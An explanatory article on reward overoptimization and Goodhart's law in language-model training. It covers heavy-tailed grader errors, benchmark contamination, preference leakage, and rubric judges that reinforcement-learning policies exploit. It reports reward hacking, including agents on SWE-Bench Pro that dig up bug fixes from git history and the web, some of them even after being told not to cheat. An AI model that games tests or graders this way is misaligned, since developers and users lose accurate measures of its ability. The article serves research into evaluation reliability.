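Some errors have a heavier tail than a normal distribution, which means that huge values are still rare but much more common. Suppose a score is the sum of quality, still normal with a variance of 1, and a single error that exceeds x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. An answer that scores 4 then has an expected quality of about 1. The expected quality falls to about 0.15 for an answer that scores 20, and to 0.015 for one that scores 200. An error above 20 occurs once in 400 answers, while a quality of even 10 almost never occurs, so nearly all the answers that score 20 or more are ordinary ones that the grader has hugely overrated.

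*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on how the error in the score is distributed. If the error is normally distributed, the effect is weak. If the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation between score and goal turns negative among the highest scores, so selecting more strictly for high scores gives worse results.

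Developers often use a KL penalty to limit the damage from a flawed reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward's errors have heavy tails, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and gaining no quality.

Under the same error distribution, one answer in a million has an error above 1,000, and those errors average 2,000. A policy that produced such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the starting model would score 20 points higher on average, with a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, less than a twentieth of the divergence for best-of-16. A policy that instead produced errors above 100,000 once in 10,000 answers would gain the same 20 points with a divergence of about 0.001 nats. The KL penalty is tiny for both policies, and at least 99% of their answers are no better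 than before.

The theorem proves that these policies exist, but training may not produce them. If the error has light tails and is independent of quality, the result reverses, and the quality of the best policy under the penalty keeps rising as the penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. For one of them, the scores of 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. They then searched for token strings with extreme scores under the same reward model. A policy that used their best string 1% of the time would have moved more than 13 nats from the starting model and gained less than 0.03 in average reward. They couldn't search every string, but this is fairly good evidence that heavy tails were not the main problem for that reward model. Heavy tails matter even less for a rubric judge, because its scores can't go above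 1.

Light tails make the decline that Gao and colleagues found harder to explain, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause one. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, quality is normally distributed and the grader scores very good and very bad answers exactly right, but its errors on middling answers have a standard deviation of 2. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the grader is unbiased. Even so, a very high score nearly always belongs to a middling answer with a large positive error, because extremely good answers are much rarer than such errors. Selecting more strictly by score then stops improving quality.

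### A policy that searches for errors

Best-of-n can only choose among answers the starting model would have written anyway. Reinforcement learning changes what the policy writes, which introduces the causal variant of Goodhart's law. In ordinary answers, length may go with quality because a well-informed writer has more to say, so a grader that rewards length will often be right. But a policy can learn to write longer answers without knowing more, and length then stops being a sign of quality.

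Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of two school tests whose scores are correlated. If a teacher trains general test-taking skills, the correlation will probably fall, because differences in those skills no longer affect both scores. By the same logic, two graders that agree closely on ordinary answers may agree less on answers from a policy trained against one of them.

Reinforcement learning is also much better at finding rare errors. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that the judge always overrates. Only 1.6% of batches of 16 answers would include the phrase. Lan and colleagues trained on 4,000 conversations with 16 answers each, so the phrase would appear about 64 times in a single pass. Each time, the algorithm would tend to make it more likely, until perhaps every answer contained it. The variance of E in the starting model's answers would give little warning, because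 the phrase was so rare.

In the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, someone with other goals responds to the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the possibly apocryphal story of a colonial government in India that offered a bounty for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect it. A policy in training is like the cobra farmers in that its reward depends only on the grader's verdict. This can make the score rise faster than the quality even if the policy has no intention to deceive.

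Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a grader deliberately, and cautioned that the fitted curves might not hold for stronger models. Today's models are far more capable, and policies trained against judges that reason before scoring have since learned to write answers that also deceive other judges.

### Later tests of the curve

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same rise and fall in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score, and the reinforcement-learning formula fitted the results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between distance and win rate but didn't remove overoptimisation, so the policies must have been exploiting more than length.

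*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the gold-grader set-up with newer models, using a gold grader with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. The possible gain grew roughly as the square root of log M or of K, whichever was smaller, where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence. This formula explained 97 to 99% of the variation.

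Their theory treats optimisation as using noisy comparisons to choose among independent normal draws, much like the best-of-16 example. It implies that a policy with a KL divergence of K can't raise quality by more than √(2K) standard deviations. For best-of-16 that limit is 1.92, while the gain is 1.77 with a perfect grader and 1.25 with the imperfect one.

The formula also suggests that extra data helps less and less. If the data is the limit, doubling the gain requires quadrupling log M. Taken literally, that means a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need a trillion. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow only as fast as log M, because a policy that moves further risks overoptimising.

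The same pattern appears when the grader is a language model. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained Qwen3-8B to write short stories and Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment experiments. Each model was rewarded according to scores from a copy of itself, while a much stronger Claude model acted as the expert. The expert's scores rose at first, then began to fall within a few hundred steps. Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. Training on the weak graders' scores raised the expert's scores by at most about 3 points for stories (8% of the direct gain) and 7 for plans (39%).

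This looks less encouraging than the HealthBench result of Ye, Yue and colleagues, whose Qwen3-32B policy tripled its score, as graded by GPT-4.1, while training against a copy of itself. The larger model may be a better grader. Physicians' rubrics probably help too, because checking whether an answer mentions safety monitoring is less error-prone than judging how good a story is.

Ye and Benton had more success when they stopped at intervals, collected the expert's written feedback on the policy's latest answers and fine-tuned the weak grader on it. With enough feedback, they recovered the full gain in both tasks, using a third of the expert's verdicts for stories and a tenth for plans. This supports the extremal explanation, since the grader improved once it had seen the new kinds of answer. Gao and colleagues' formula predicts a similar benefit. If the developer updates the grader at k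 equally spaced points, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k, provided α and β stay constant, but the regressional part of the gap doesn't shrink.

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlated only weakly with the performance of policies trained against those models, so the benchmarks may be a poor guide to which graders will hold up. They used the degree of overoptimisation to work out how to design a better benchmark. Its good and bad answers should differ as little as possible except in correctness, and it should compare many answers of each kind, drawn from a variety of models.

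Ye and Benton measured how closely the weak grader's preferences among answers to the same prompt matched the expert's. A closer match before training usually led to better results, but some graders with a reasonable match still failed quickly once training began.

Kim and colleagues also warn against designing benchmarks only to track overoptimisation. They recommend treating it as a tool rather than the goal, because designs that tracked it extremely closely were worse at predicting some other results of training.

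## How it differs from training on the test questions

Benchmark contamination, the leaking of test material into the training data, is the better-known way for training to inflate a score. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports it in a benchmark that asks models to fix real bugs from open-source software. All three of the leading models that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 recalled the fix for one bug from the task's ID and part of its description. Because the benchmark scores fixes by running tests rather than using a judge, the models could not have gained by learning a judge's preferences, but they had seen some of the answers.

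### Items and scoring

| | Contamination | Training on the grader |
|---|---|---|
| What leaks | Questions, answers or close variants | The scoring |
| What the model learns | Answers, or the pattern behind them | What this grader rewards |
| Which tasks are exposed | The leaked questions and others like them | Any task this grader scores |
| Do new questions cure it? | Yes, if they differ enough from the old ones | No, if the grader stays the same |
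| Can a search for overlapping text find it? | Yes for exact copies, rarely for rewordings | Usually not |

Developers usually look for contamination by searching their training data for text from the benchmark. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, searched all the models' training data for 8-grams (runs of eight words or tokens) from 208 benchmarks. In the worst-affected part of the data, only 0.026% of documents matched.

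A low match rate can be misleading, because a reworded question shares few 8-grams with the original. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3 for "semantic duplicates", items from which a model can learn enough to solve a test question despite different wording. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a CodeForces test of competitive programming. They then ran the filters that several AI companies had described in their model releases, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

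When a developer trains on a grader, the training data may share no text with the benchmark. The training prompts can come from anywhere, and the grader's verdicts are just numbers. A search might find a copied rubric or grading prompt, but only someone with access to the developer's training code and logs could run that search.

New questions are a better remedy for contamination than text searches, but only if they differ enough from the old ones. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on rewritten versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86 and 88%, and by as much on the half whose questions the model had never seen in any form. Accuracy did not rise on a related test of detective puzzles, but the model was close to guessing on that test, so this is weak evidence that the improvement was narrow. In a more realistic experiment,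 with four duplicates of each leaked question per 10,000 training examples, accuracy on the unseen half was still 10 to 11 points higher than after clean training. Replacing a benchmark's questions with new ones written in the same way may therefore remove only part of the inflation.

*When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) defines contamination broadly, with three levels: exact copies, rewordings, and other questions from the same distribution, such as a second random split of the same benchmark. By this definition, even the HealthBench experiments by Bablani and colleagues and by Lan and colleagues were contaminated. I would keep the word for the first two levels, because training on one split and testing on another is ordinary practice in machine learning. But a system trained on questions from the same distribution does have a real advantage over one that has never seen that kind of question.

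### New questions, same grader

Even if physicians wrote 500 new conversations for HealthBench and kept them secret, a model trained with GPT-4.1 as its grader could still exploit GPT-4.1's grading errors on those conversations. The table shows how training on the test questions and training on the grader can occur separately or together.

| | Grader kept out of training | Grader used in training |
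|---|---|---|
| **New, secret questions** | Neither fault | The score can rise through the grader's errors |
| **Questions in the training data** | The score can rise through remembered answers | Both can happen |

An experiment in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) belongs in the top right cell. Policies were trained with the small model Qwen3-4B as the judge. On a separate test set, they soon scored much higher when Qwen3-4B graded them, but only a little higher when the larger gpt-oss-120b did.

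Just as new questions can't reveal that a model exploits the grader's errors, a second grader can't reveal contamination, because it will rightly give full marks to a correct answer the model remembered. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies threats to a score by the safeguard each one defeats, and similarly concludes that a private test set prevents only one kind of score inflation.

Even a secret test can leak through its scores. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether AI agents take shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks, lists repeated queries to the same held-out data as one way the evaluation can reach a model. With 100 secret yes/no questions, for example, a developer could change one answer at a time, see whether the total score rises or falls, and work out the whole answer key in about 100 submissions. This works even if the grader makes no errors, and the key would not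 help on a new set of questions.

### Data from the benchmark's source

Some training data resembles a benchmark's questions and may also reflect its graders' preferences. Chatbot Arena is a website where people submit a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Companies with models on the site receive many of these prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) measured how much training on such data could help.

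Researchers fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. The rest came from a general collection of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, where GPT-4o compared the version's answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge with an answer key.

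| Share of Arena data | ArenaHard win rate | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU fell slightly. Repeated questions probably explain only a minority of the gain. Of the prompts the researchers received through the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% if near-copies count. If ArenaHard overlapped with the training data at the higher rate, winning every repeated prompt would add at most 9 points to the win rate, but the gain was 26. The rest probably came from something more general, such as practice with the kinds of request Arena users make or the style of answer that wins.

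Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. I think MMLU is too different from the Arena to show this. A model can get much better at answering open-ended requests without learning more of the facts that MMLU tests. Open-ended prompts from another source would have been a fairer comparison, and a second judge would have helped show whether GPT-4o's preferences mattered. GPT-4o supplied no rewards in this experiment, but some of the answers in the Arena data may have come from it or related models.

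LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly objected that the 112% relative gain was measured on a fixed set of prompts with an LLM judge and no human votes, so it didn't show what would happen on Chatbot Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match the Arena's, but a match across ordinary models may not hold for models trained on Arena data. The objection doesn't weaken the result for ArenaHard, which is the kind of model-graded benchmark at issue here.

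### Judges and their students

A model can pick up a judge's preferences by training on text the judge wrote, even if the judge never scores anything during training. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. They fine-tuned a separate copy of a small "student" model on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against one another on ArenaHard and on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 prompts.

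The preference leakage score measures how much each judge favours its own student, compared with the other judge. On AlpacaEval, with Mistral-7B as the student, GPT-4o gave its own student a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's. Gemini gave the same student only 36.8%. The calculation has three steps:

1. The average win rate for GPT-4o's student is (55.1 + 36.8) / 2 = 45.95%. GPT-4o's figure is higher than this by 9.15 points, or 19.9% of the average.
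2. Gemini's student won 63.2% of the time according to Gemini and 44.9% according to GPT-4o, which averages 54.05%. Gemini's figure is higher by 9.15 points, or 16.9%.
3. The score is the mean of the two percentages, 18.4%.

When the students are about evenly matched, the score is roughly the gap, in percentage points, between the win rates that the two judges give the same student. A score near 20% is therefore large enough to reverse many rankings.

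Averaged over the two benchmarks, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was 23.6% with Mistral-7B as the student and 27.9% with the larger Qwen-2.5-14B. For Llama and Gemini it was 16.4% and 21.9%. For GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero with both students. This doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were fair, because if both favour the same style of answer, they will agree about each other's students, and a score based on their disagreement can't detect the shared bias. A high score also doesn't show which judge is wrong. Li and colleagues had three people compare answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and by that standard Gemini favoured its students most and Llama least.

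The bias also affected the scores of models that had learned from the judge indirectly. The next results are for Mistral-7B students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

| Source of the student's training answers | Average leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge itself | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge, answering the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge, answering different prompts | 22.3% |
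| A model from the same series as the judge | 8.9% |
| A model from the same family but another series | 2.8% |

In the third row, a model trained on the judge's answers wrote answers to other prompts, and the judge still favoured a new student trained on those. The new student's training data didn't need to contain the original prompts or the judge's own text, so the judge's influence is very hard to find by searching for overlap.

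When the student learned from each judge's preferences through DPO, the leakage score was only 5.2%, showing much less bias than when it copied the judge's prose. Learning from preferences is closer to training on the grader in the strict sense, but this was a single round on a fixed set of answers, without the repeated search of reinforcement learning.

Much of the bias seems to come from style. The judges could not reliably identify their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written an answer 82% of the time, against 33% by chance. When the researchers had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style but keep their content, the score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Leakage was lowest on questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and higher on writing and programming.

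### Contamination that returns after training

Contamination can also be mistaken for an effect of reinforcement learning. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) trained two copies of each of four small open models, with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, on 25 billion more tokens of text. One copy was trained on clean text. For the other, the first 2 billion tokens included the test questions from MBPP and GSM8K (a set of school arithmetic problems) five times.

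The contaminated copies improved sharply on the leaked tests, but their advantage over the uncontaminated copies had almost disappeared by the end of the 25 billion tokens. The researchers then trained both on clean material, either with supervised fine-tuning (imitating worked solutions) or with GRPO. The advantage returned, exceeding 2 percentage points in nearly every comparison and reaching about 4 in the largest.

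After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated copies did better only on the leaked benchmarks. After GRPO, they also did better, by a smaller margin, on two tests that had not leaked, GSMPlus (another arithmetic test) and HumanEval (another Python test). In arithmetic, as models got larger, the difference between the leaked and unleaked tests grew after supervised fine-tuning but shrank after GRPO.

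Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that GRPO turned some of the leaked material into general skill. GSMPlus is doubtful evidence for this, because it consists of altered GSM8K questions, some of which may be close enough to the originals to count as semantic duplicates. HumanEval is better evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues also saw HumanEval scores rise, from 55% to 67%, after training on reworded MBPP problems, so practice on one set of Python exercises can plausibly help with another. However, the effects in the GRPO experiment were small, and its error bars don't include variation between training runs.

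The rewards came from fixed rules, such as 2 points for the right number, and not from a judge's preferences. A team that trained these contaminated models against an LLM judge could see the same kind of rise and attribute it to the judge. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) described a similar mistake in published work. Several teams had reported that reinforcement learning with little or no outside supervision greatly improved Qwen2.5's mathematics, but the model had probably already seen the standard tests. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only accurate rewards, not random or incorrect ones, produced steady gains.

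### Shortcuts in the test environment

A model can also find the answer while taking the test. *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, by Adams, Patankar and Martin, describes a case at Poolside, a company that builds coding models. During a reinforcement-learning run, its Laguna M.1 model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, jumped 20% over one weekend. The new score, about 64%, would have put the model at the top of the leaderboard. The team suspected a trick because other benchmarks showed no similar jump.

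SWE-Bench Pro gives an agent a copy of a software project from just before somebody fixed a bug. These copies still contained the project's later version history, including the fix. The agent searched the history for the fix and used it as a guide. After Poolside removed the history, agents looked for solutions on GitHub, in package registries and in web archives. Telling agents explicitly not to cheat reduced this behaviour but didn't end it.

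Finding a bug's fix in the environment differs from both contamination and exploiting the grader. The model may never have seen the fix in training, and the tests correctly passed its code because the code worked. A second grader would have passed it too. Using bugs that no model has seen before doesn't solve the problem if their fixes are left in the environment. The remedy is to seal the environment. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes one way to do this, by hiding the original history, giving the agent a project with a single starting version, and blocking access to GitHub.

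Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the coding company Cursor audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-Bench Pro. The model had looked up the fix in 63% of its successful attempts. With the history removed and internet access restricted, its score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Looked-up fixes accounted for about 55 points of Opus 4.8's original score, but the model lost only 14, so it could apparently solve most of those bugs unaided. Some of the loss may reflect legitimate uses of the web, although the older Opus 4.6 lost less than 1 point under the same restrictions.

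A policy could exploit a grader's errors even if the grader isn't a language model. The tests in SWE-Bench Pro, for example, have errors. OpenAI had recommended the benchmark as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, partly because it found less contamination there. It withdrew that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating from an audit that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Many of the tests reject correct fixes, which lowers scores. Others check too little of the requested feature and pass incomplete fixes, which human reviewers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. A policy rewarded by these incomplete tests could learn to write code that passes without fully working.

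## Rubric-trained language models scored by other judges

Gunjal and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini both to reward their medical policies and to grade them on HealthBench, so their results can't show how much of the gain another judge would confirm. Gunjal later took part in a study that tested this. In May 2026, a team at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, published *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026). One judge supplied the rewards, and three stronger judges regraded the same answers. The study found that a weak judge increasingly rewarded the policy for things its answers didn't contain, and that a strong judge couldn't make up for gaps in the rubric.

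### Two training judges and a panel

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, and the model generated 16 answers per prompt. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. All other settings were the same.

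The held-out graders were a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each from a different company. The panel had the same rubrics and grading instructions as the training judges, so any difference between a training judge's scores and the panel's scores for the same answers had to come from how the models applied the rubric.

Before training, the researchers compared the candidate judges' verdicts with the panel's majority verdict on answers from the untrained policy. In the table, a wrong pass is a criterion that the judge marked as met but the panel's majority did not.

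| Judge | Subject | Agreement with panel | Wrong passes | Wrong fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

Both judges made more wrong passes than wrong fails. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on imperfect graders in reinforcement learning, concludes that most errors by rubric judges in general are wrong passes. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) explains that wrong passes are more harmful because they reward answers that should have failed, while wrong fails can slow learning. Training also makes wrongly passed answers more common, so a judge that wrongly passes few answers at first can wrongly pass many of those the policy learns to write.

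### The exploitation rate

The researchers saved a checkpoint every 25 training steps and had the training judge and the panel grade its answers to 300 test prompts. They then looked only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marked as met at this checkpoint but not at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, weighted by points, that all three panel judges reject:

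Exploitation rate = Σ(w × N × J) / Σ(w × N)

Here w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise, and J is 1 if the whole panel rejects it and 0 otherwise.

Four criteria from the insulin example can illustrate the calculation. The verdicts in this table are hypothetical.

| Criterion | Points | Training judge, previous checkpoint | Training judge, this checkpoint | Panel judges who reject it |
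|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why insulin is needed | 5 | met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Gives safety-monitoring instructions | 7 | not met | met | 0 of 3 |
| Addresses the fear of needles | 6 | not met | met | 3 of 3 |
| Recommends consulting a clinician about doses | 4 | not met | met | 2 of 3 |

The first criterion is excluded because the judge had already credited it. The other three are worth 17 points, and the whole panel rejects only the one about needles, worth 6 points, so the rate is 6/17, or 35%. If two votes were enough to reject a credit, the rate would be 10/17, or 59%.

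The measure counts only new credits, so it captures what the policy is learning at that moment and excludes errors the judge already made on the untrained model. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a simpler measure, the share of all criteria that the training judge passes and a stronger judge rejects.

### Results with weak and strong judges

| Subject | Training judge | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
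| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel unanimously judged about two-thirds of each new batch of credits to be wrong. That share applies only to new credits, not to the policy's total score. As the policy runs out of real improvements, errors make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. A criterion can also count as newly credited because the policy happened to word its answer differently this time.

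The panel's scores give a better idea of how much the policy improved. In the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450. In science it rose from 0.302 to 0.357 and ended at 0.353. Training against the weak judge improved the answers by the panel's standard, but nearly all the improvement came in the first half of training. GPT-4o-mini's own score kept rising almost to the last checkpoint, so a developer who watched only that score would have had no reason to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning signal that is based on the policy's own probabilities and can be computed without a panel.

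The researchers also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. Neither HealthBench's rubrics nor GPT-4.1 was used in training.

| Training step | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

With the weak judge, the HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell. Mahmoud and colleagues say it lost a quarter of its gain, but the scores in their table give about 19%. With the strong judge, the score rose until step 350 and then barely changed. Training on the weak judge still produced about 60% of the strong judge's final gain.

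Larger policies exploited the weak judge just as much. The researchers repeated the medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, using the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Both policies' exploitation rates started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as the 7-billion-parameter policy's rate had. The panel still gave the larger policies higher scores, so their answers were better overall.

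All three policies are small by current standards. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so a repeat run might give somewhat different figures.

### How reliable is the panel?

The panel consists of language models, so its verdicts are not ground truth. The researchers checked its members against about 3,200 pass/fail labels that experts in each subject had given to answers by GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. The members' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.794 to 0.813. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.80 in both subjects, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.763 in medicine and 0.745 in science.

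Measured against the experts, GPT-OSS-120B, the stronger training judge, was about as accurate as the panel. Its exploitation rate of 15 to 28% probably includes many cases in which it was right and the panel was wrong. GPT-4o-mini's much higher rates are harder to explain by panel errors, especially because they rose during training while the HealthBench score fell.

On these ordinary answers, the weak judge was only 4 points less accurate than the strong one in medicine and 6 points less accurate in science, yet its exploitation rate ended up about three times as high. Judges with similar accuracy before training can therefore differ greatly in how often a policy exploits them once it is optimised against them.

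The exploitation rate is conservative because it counts a credit as incorrect only when all three judges reject it. In the insulin example, one dissenting judge was enough to clear the credit for consulting a clinician. The rate also leaves out any false credit that the panel accepts by mistake. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore call it a lower bound on the true rate of incorrect credits. But this assumes that the panel's unanimous rejections are always right, and some are not. Against the experts' labels, the unanimous verdict had a macro-F1 of about 0.80, no better than a single panel member.

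### Three kinds of judging error

The four runs produced 53,447 incorrect credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and the judges' explanations and wrote a sentence explaining the training judge's error. A smaller model then sorted these sentences into categories. The three main kinds of error were about equally common.

| Error | Share of cases | Invented criterion | What the invented reply contains |
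|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a compound requirement | 36.0% | Lists the signs of low blood sugar and explains how to treat it | The signs, but no treatment |
| The judge treats something implied as if the reply had stated it | 34.6% | States that insulin needles are much thinner than vaccine needles | "Most people find the injections easier than they expected" |
| The judge matches the topic but not the exact claim | 29.4% | Tells the patient to check her blood sugar before driving | Advice to check her blood sugar regularly |

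In each example, the judge marks the criterion as met. The reply is relevant and sounds helpful, and a hurried human grader might well pass it too. A policy can produce such replies just by mentioning more topics, because a brief mention sometimes earns the same points as a full explanation.

In the largest subcategory, with 32.9% of all cases, the judges passed a criterion when the reply met only one of its two required parts, even though the grading instructions explicitly told them to pass a criterion only if the reply met every part.

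GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three types of error hardly differed between the judges, between medicine and science, or over the course of training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from basic limits of checking rubrics rather than the weaknesses of one model. The criteria may explain much of the similarity. If many criteria have two parts, a policy will write many answers that meet only one of them, whichever judge is grading. A better judge will catch more near misses of every kind, which reduces total errors without changing their proportions much.

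There is independent evidence that judges make errors on the same cases. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared LLM judges with "decision models", which choose among fixed answers and write no reasoning. On the most confident errors of one decision model, Jev, LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. Some of these shared errors may be mistakes in the human labels, but the two kinds of judge work so differently that one might have expected much less overlap.

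How the researchers sorted the errors may also have made the judges look more alike. The three categories are so broad that almost any wrong pass fits one of them, since a reply that seems to meet a criterion but doesn't will usually be incomplete, vague or slightly off the point. The same model also wrote all the descriptions. Two judges could therefore have similar proportions of errors in each category while making quite different specific mistakes.

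### When the rubric is at fault

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still prefer the worse answer. Suppose a rubric lists six things that a reply about insulin should mention, but has no criterion about storage and no general penalty for errors. A reply that mentions all six but tells the patient to freeze her insulin, which would ruin it, gets full marks from a judge that applies the rubric perfectly.

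Mahmoud and colleagues looked for this kind of fault by comparing answers to 500 prompts from the medical policy trained with the strong judge and from the untrained model. The panel of three models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

The judges without rubrics also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

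| Quality | Untrained model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, which may be because of how the rubrics were weighted. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria, and 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, such as a particular fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor. Only 8.6% went to avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of "should contain" criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of "should avoid" criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

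Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong, so a policy can earn more points by adding material and lose few or none if the additions are irrelevant or false. The study didn't test this explanation directly by changing the balance of the rubrics and training again. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in its own medical policies and attributes it more to how rubrics add up the points.

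*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared answers from different models and found that longer answers to the same question usually scored higher. But the models that wrote 2.3 times as much as the others had almost the same average score, 0.868 against 0.875. The judges rewarded answers for covering more criteria, and length helped only when it added coverage. If the judges in the Scale AI study behaved the same way, the rubric rewarded the policy for writing more even though they had no bias towards length.

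The two faults need different tests and different remedies:

| | Fault of the judge | Fault of the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The judge passes a criterion that the answer doesn't meet | The answer meets the criteria but is worse in ways they don't cover |
| How to detect it | Keep the rubric and change the judge | Keep the judges and take away the rubric |
| Does a more accurate judge fix it? | Yes, to the extent that it makes fewer errors | No |

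A flaw in the judge produces an evaluator-specific gain, because other judges won't give the undeserved points. A flaw in the rubric acts like a shared grader error, because every judge that applies the rubric correctly will give the points. Most real policies will exploit both flaws. Training with a better judge prevented more than half of the loss in quality, but not all of it. In medicine, policies trained with GPT-4o-mini lost 2.26 points of overall quality, while those trained with GPT-OSS-120B lost 0.95. In science, the losses were 1.65 and 0.31.

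HealthBench scores didn't show the remaining damage, even though the benchmark used new questions, physicians' criteria and a judge that had played no part in training. The medical policy trained with the strong judge improved its score by 45%, from 0.212 to 0.308, while the overall rating that judges without a rubric gave the same kind of answers fell from 4.64 to 4.41. In 718 conversations, a majority of the panel had a clear favourite both with and without the rubric. The panel favoured the trained policy in 68% of them when it used the rubric, but favoured the untrained model in 57% when it didn't.

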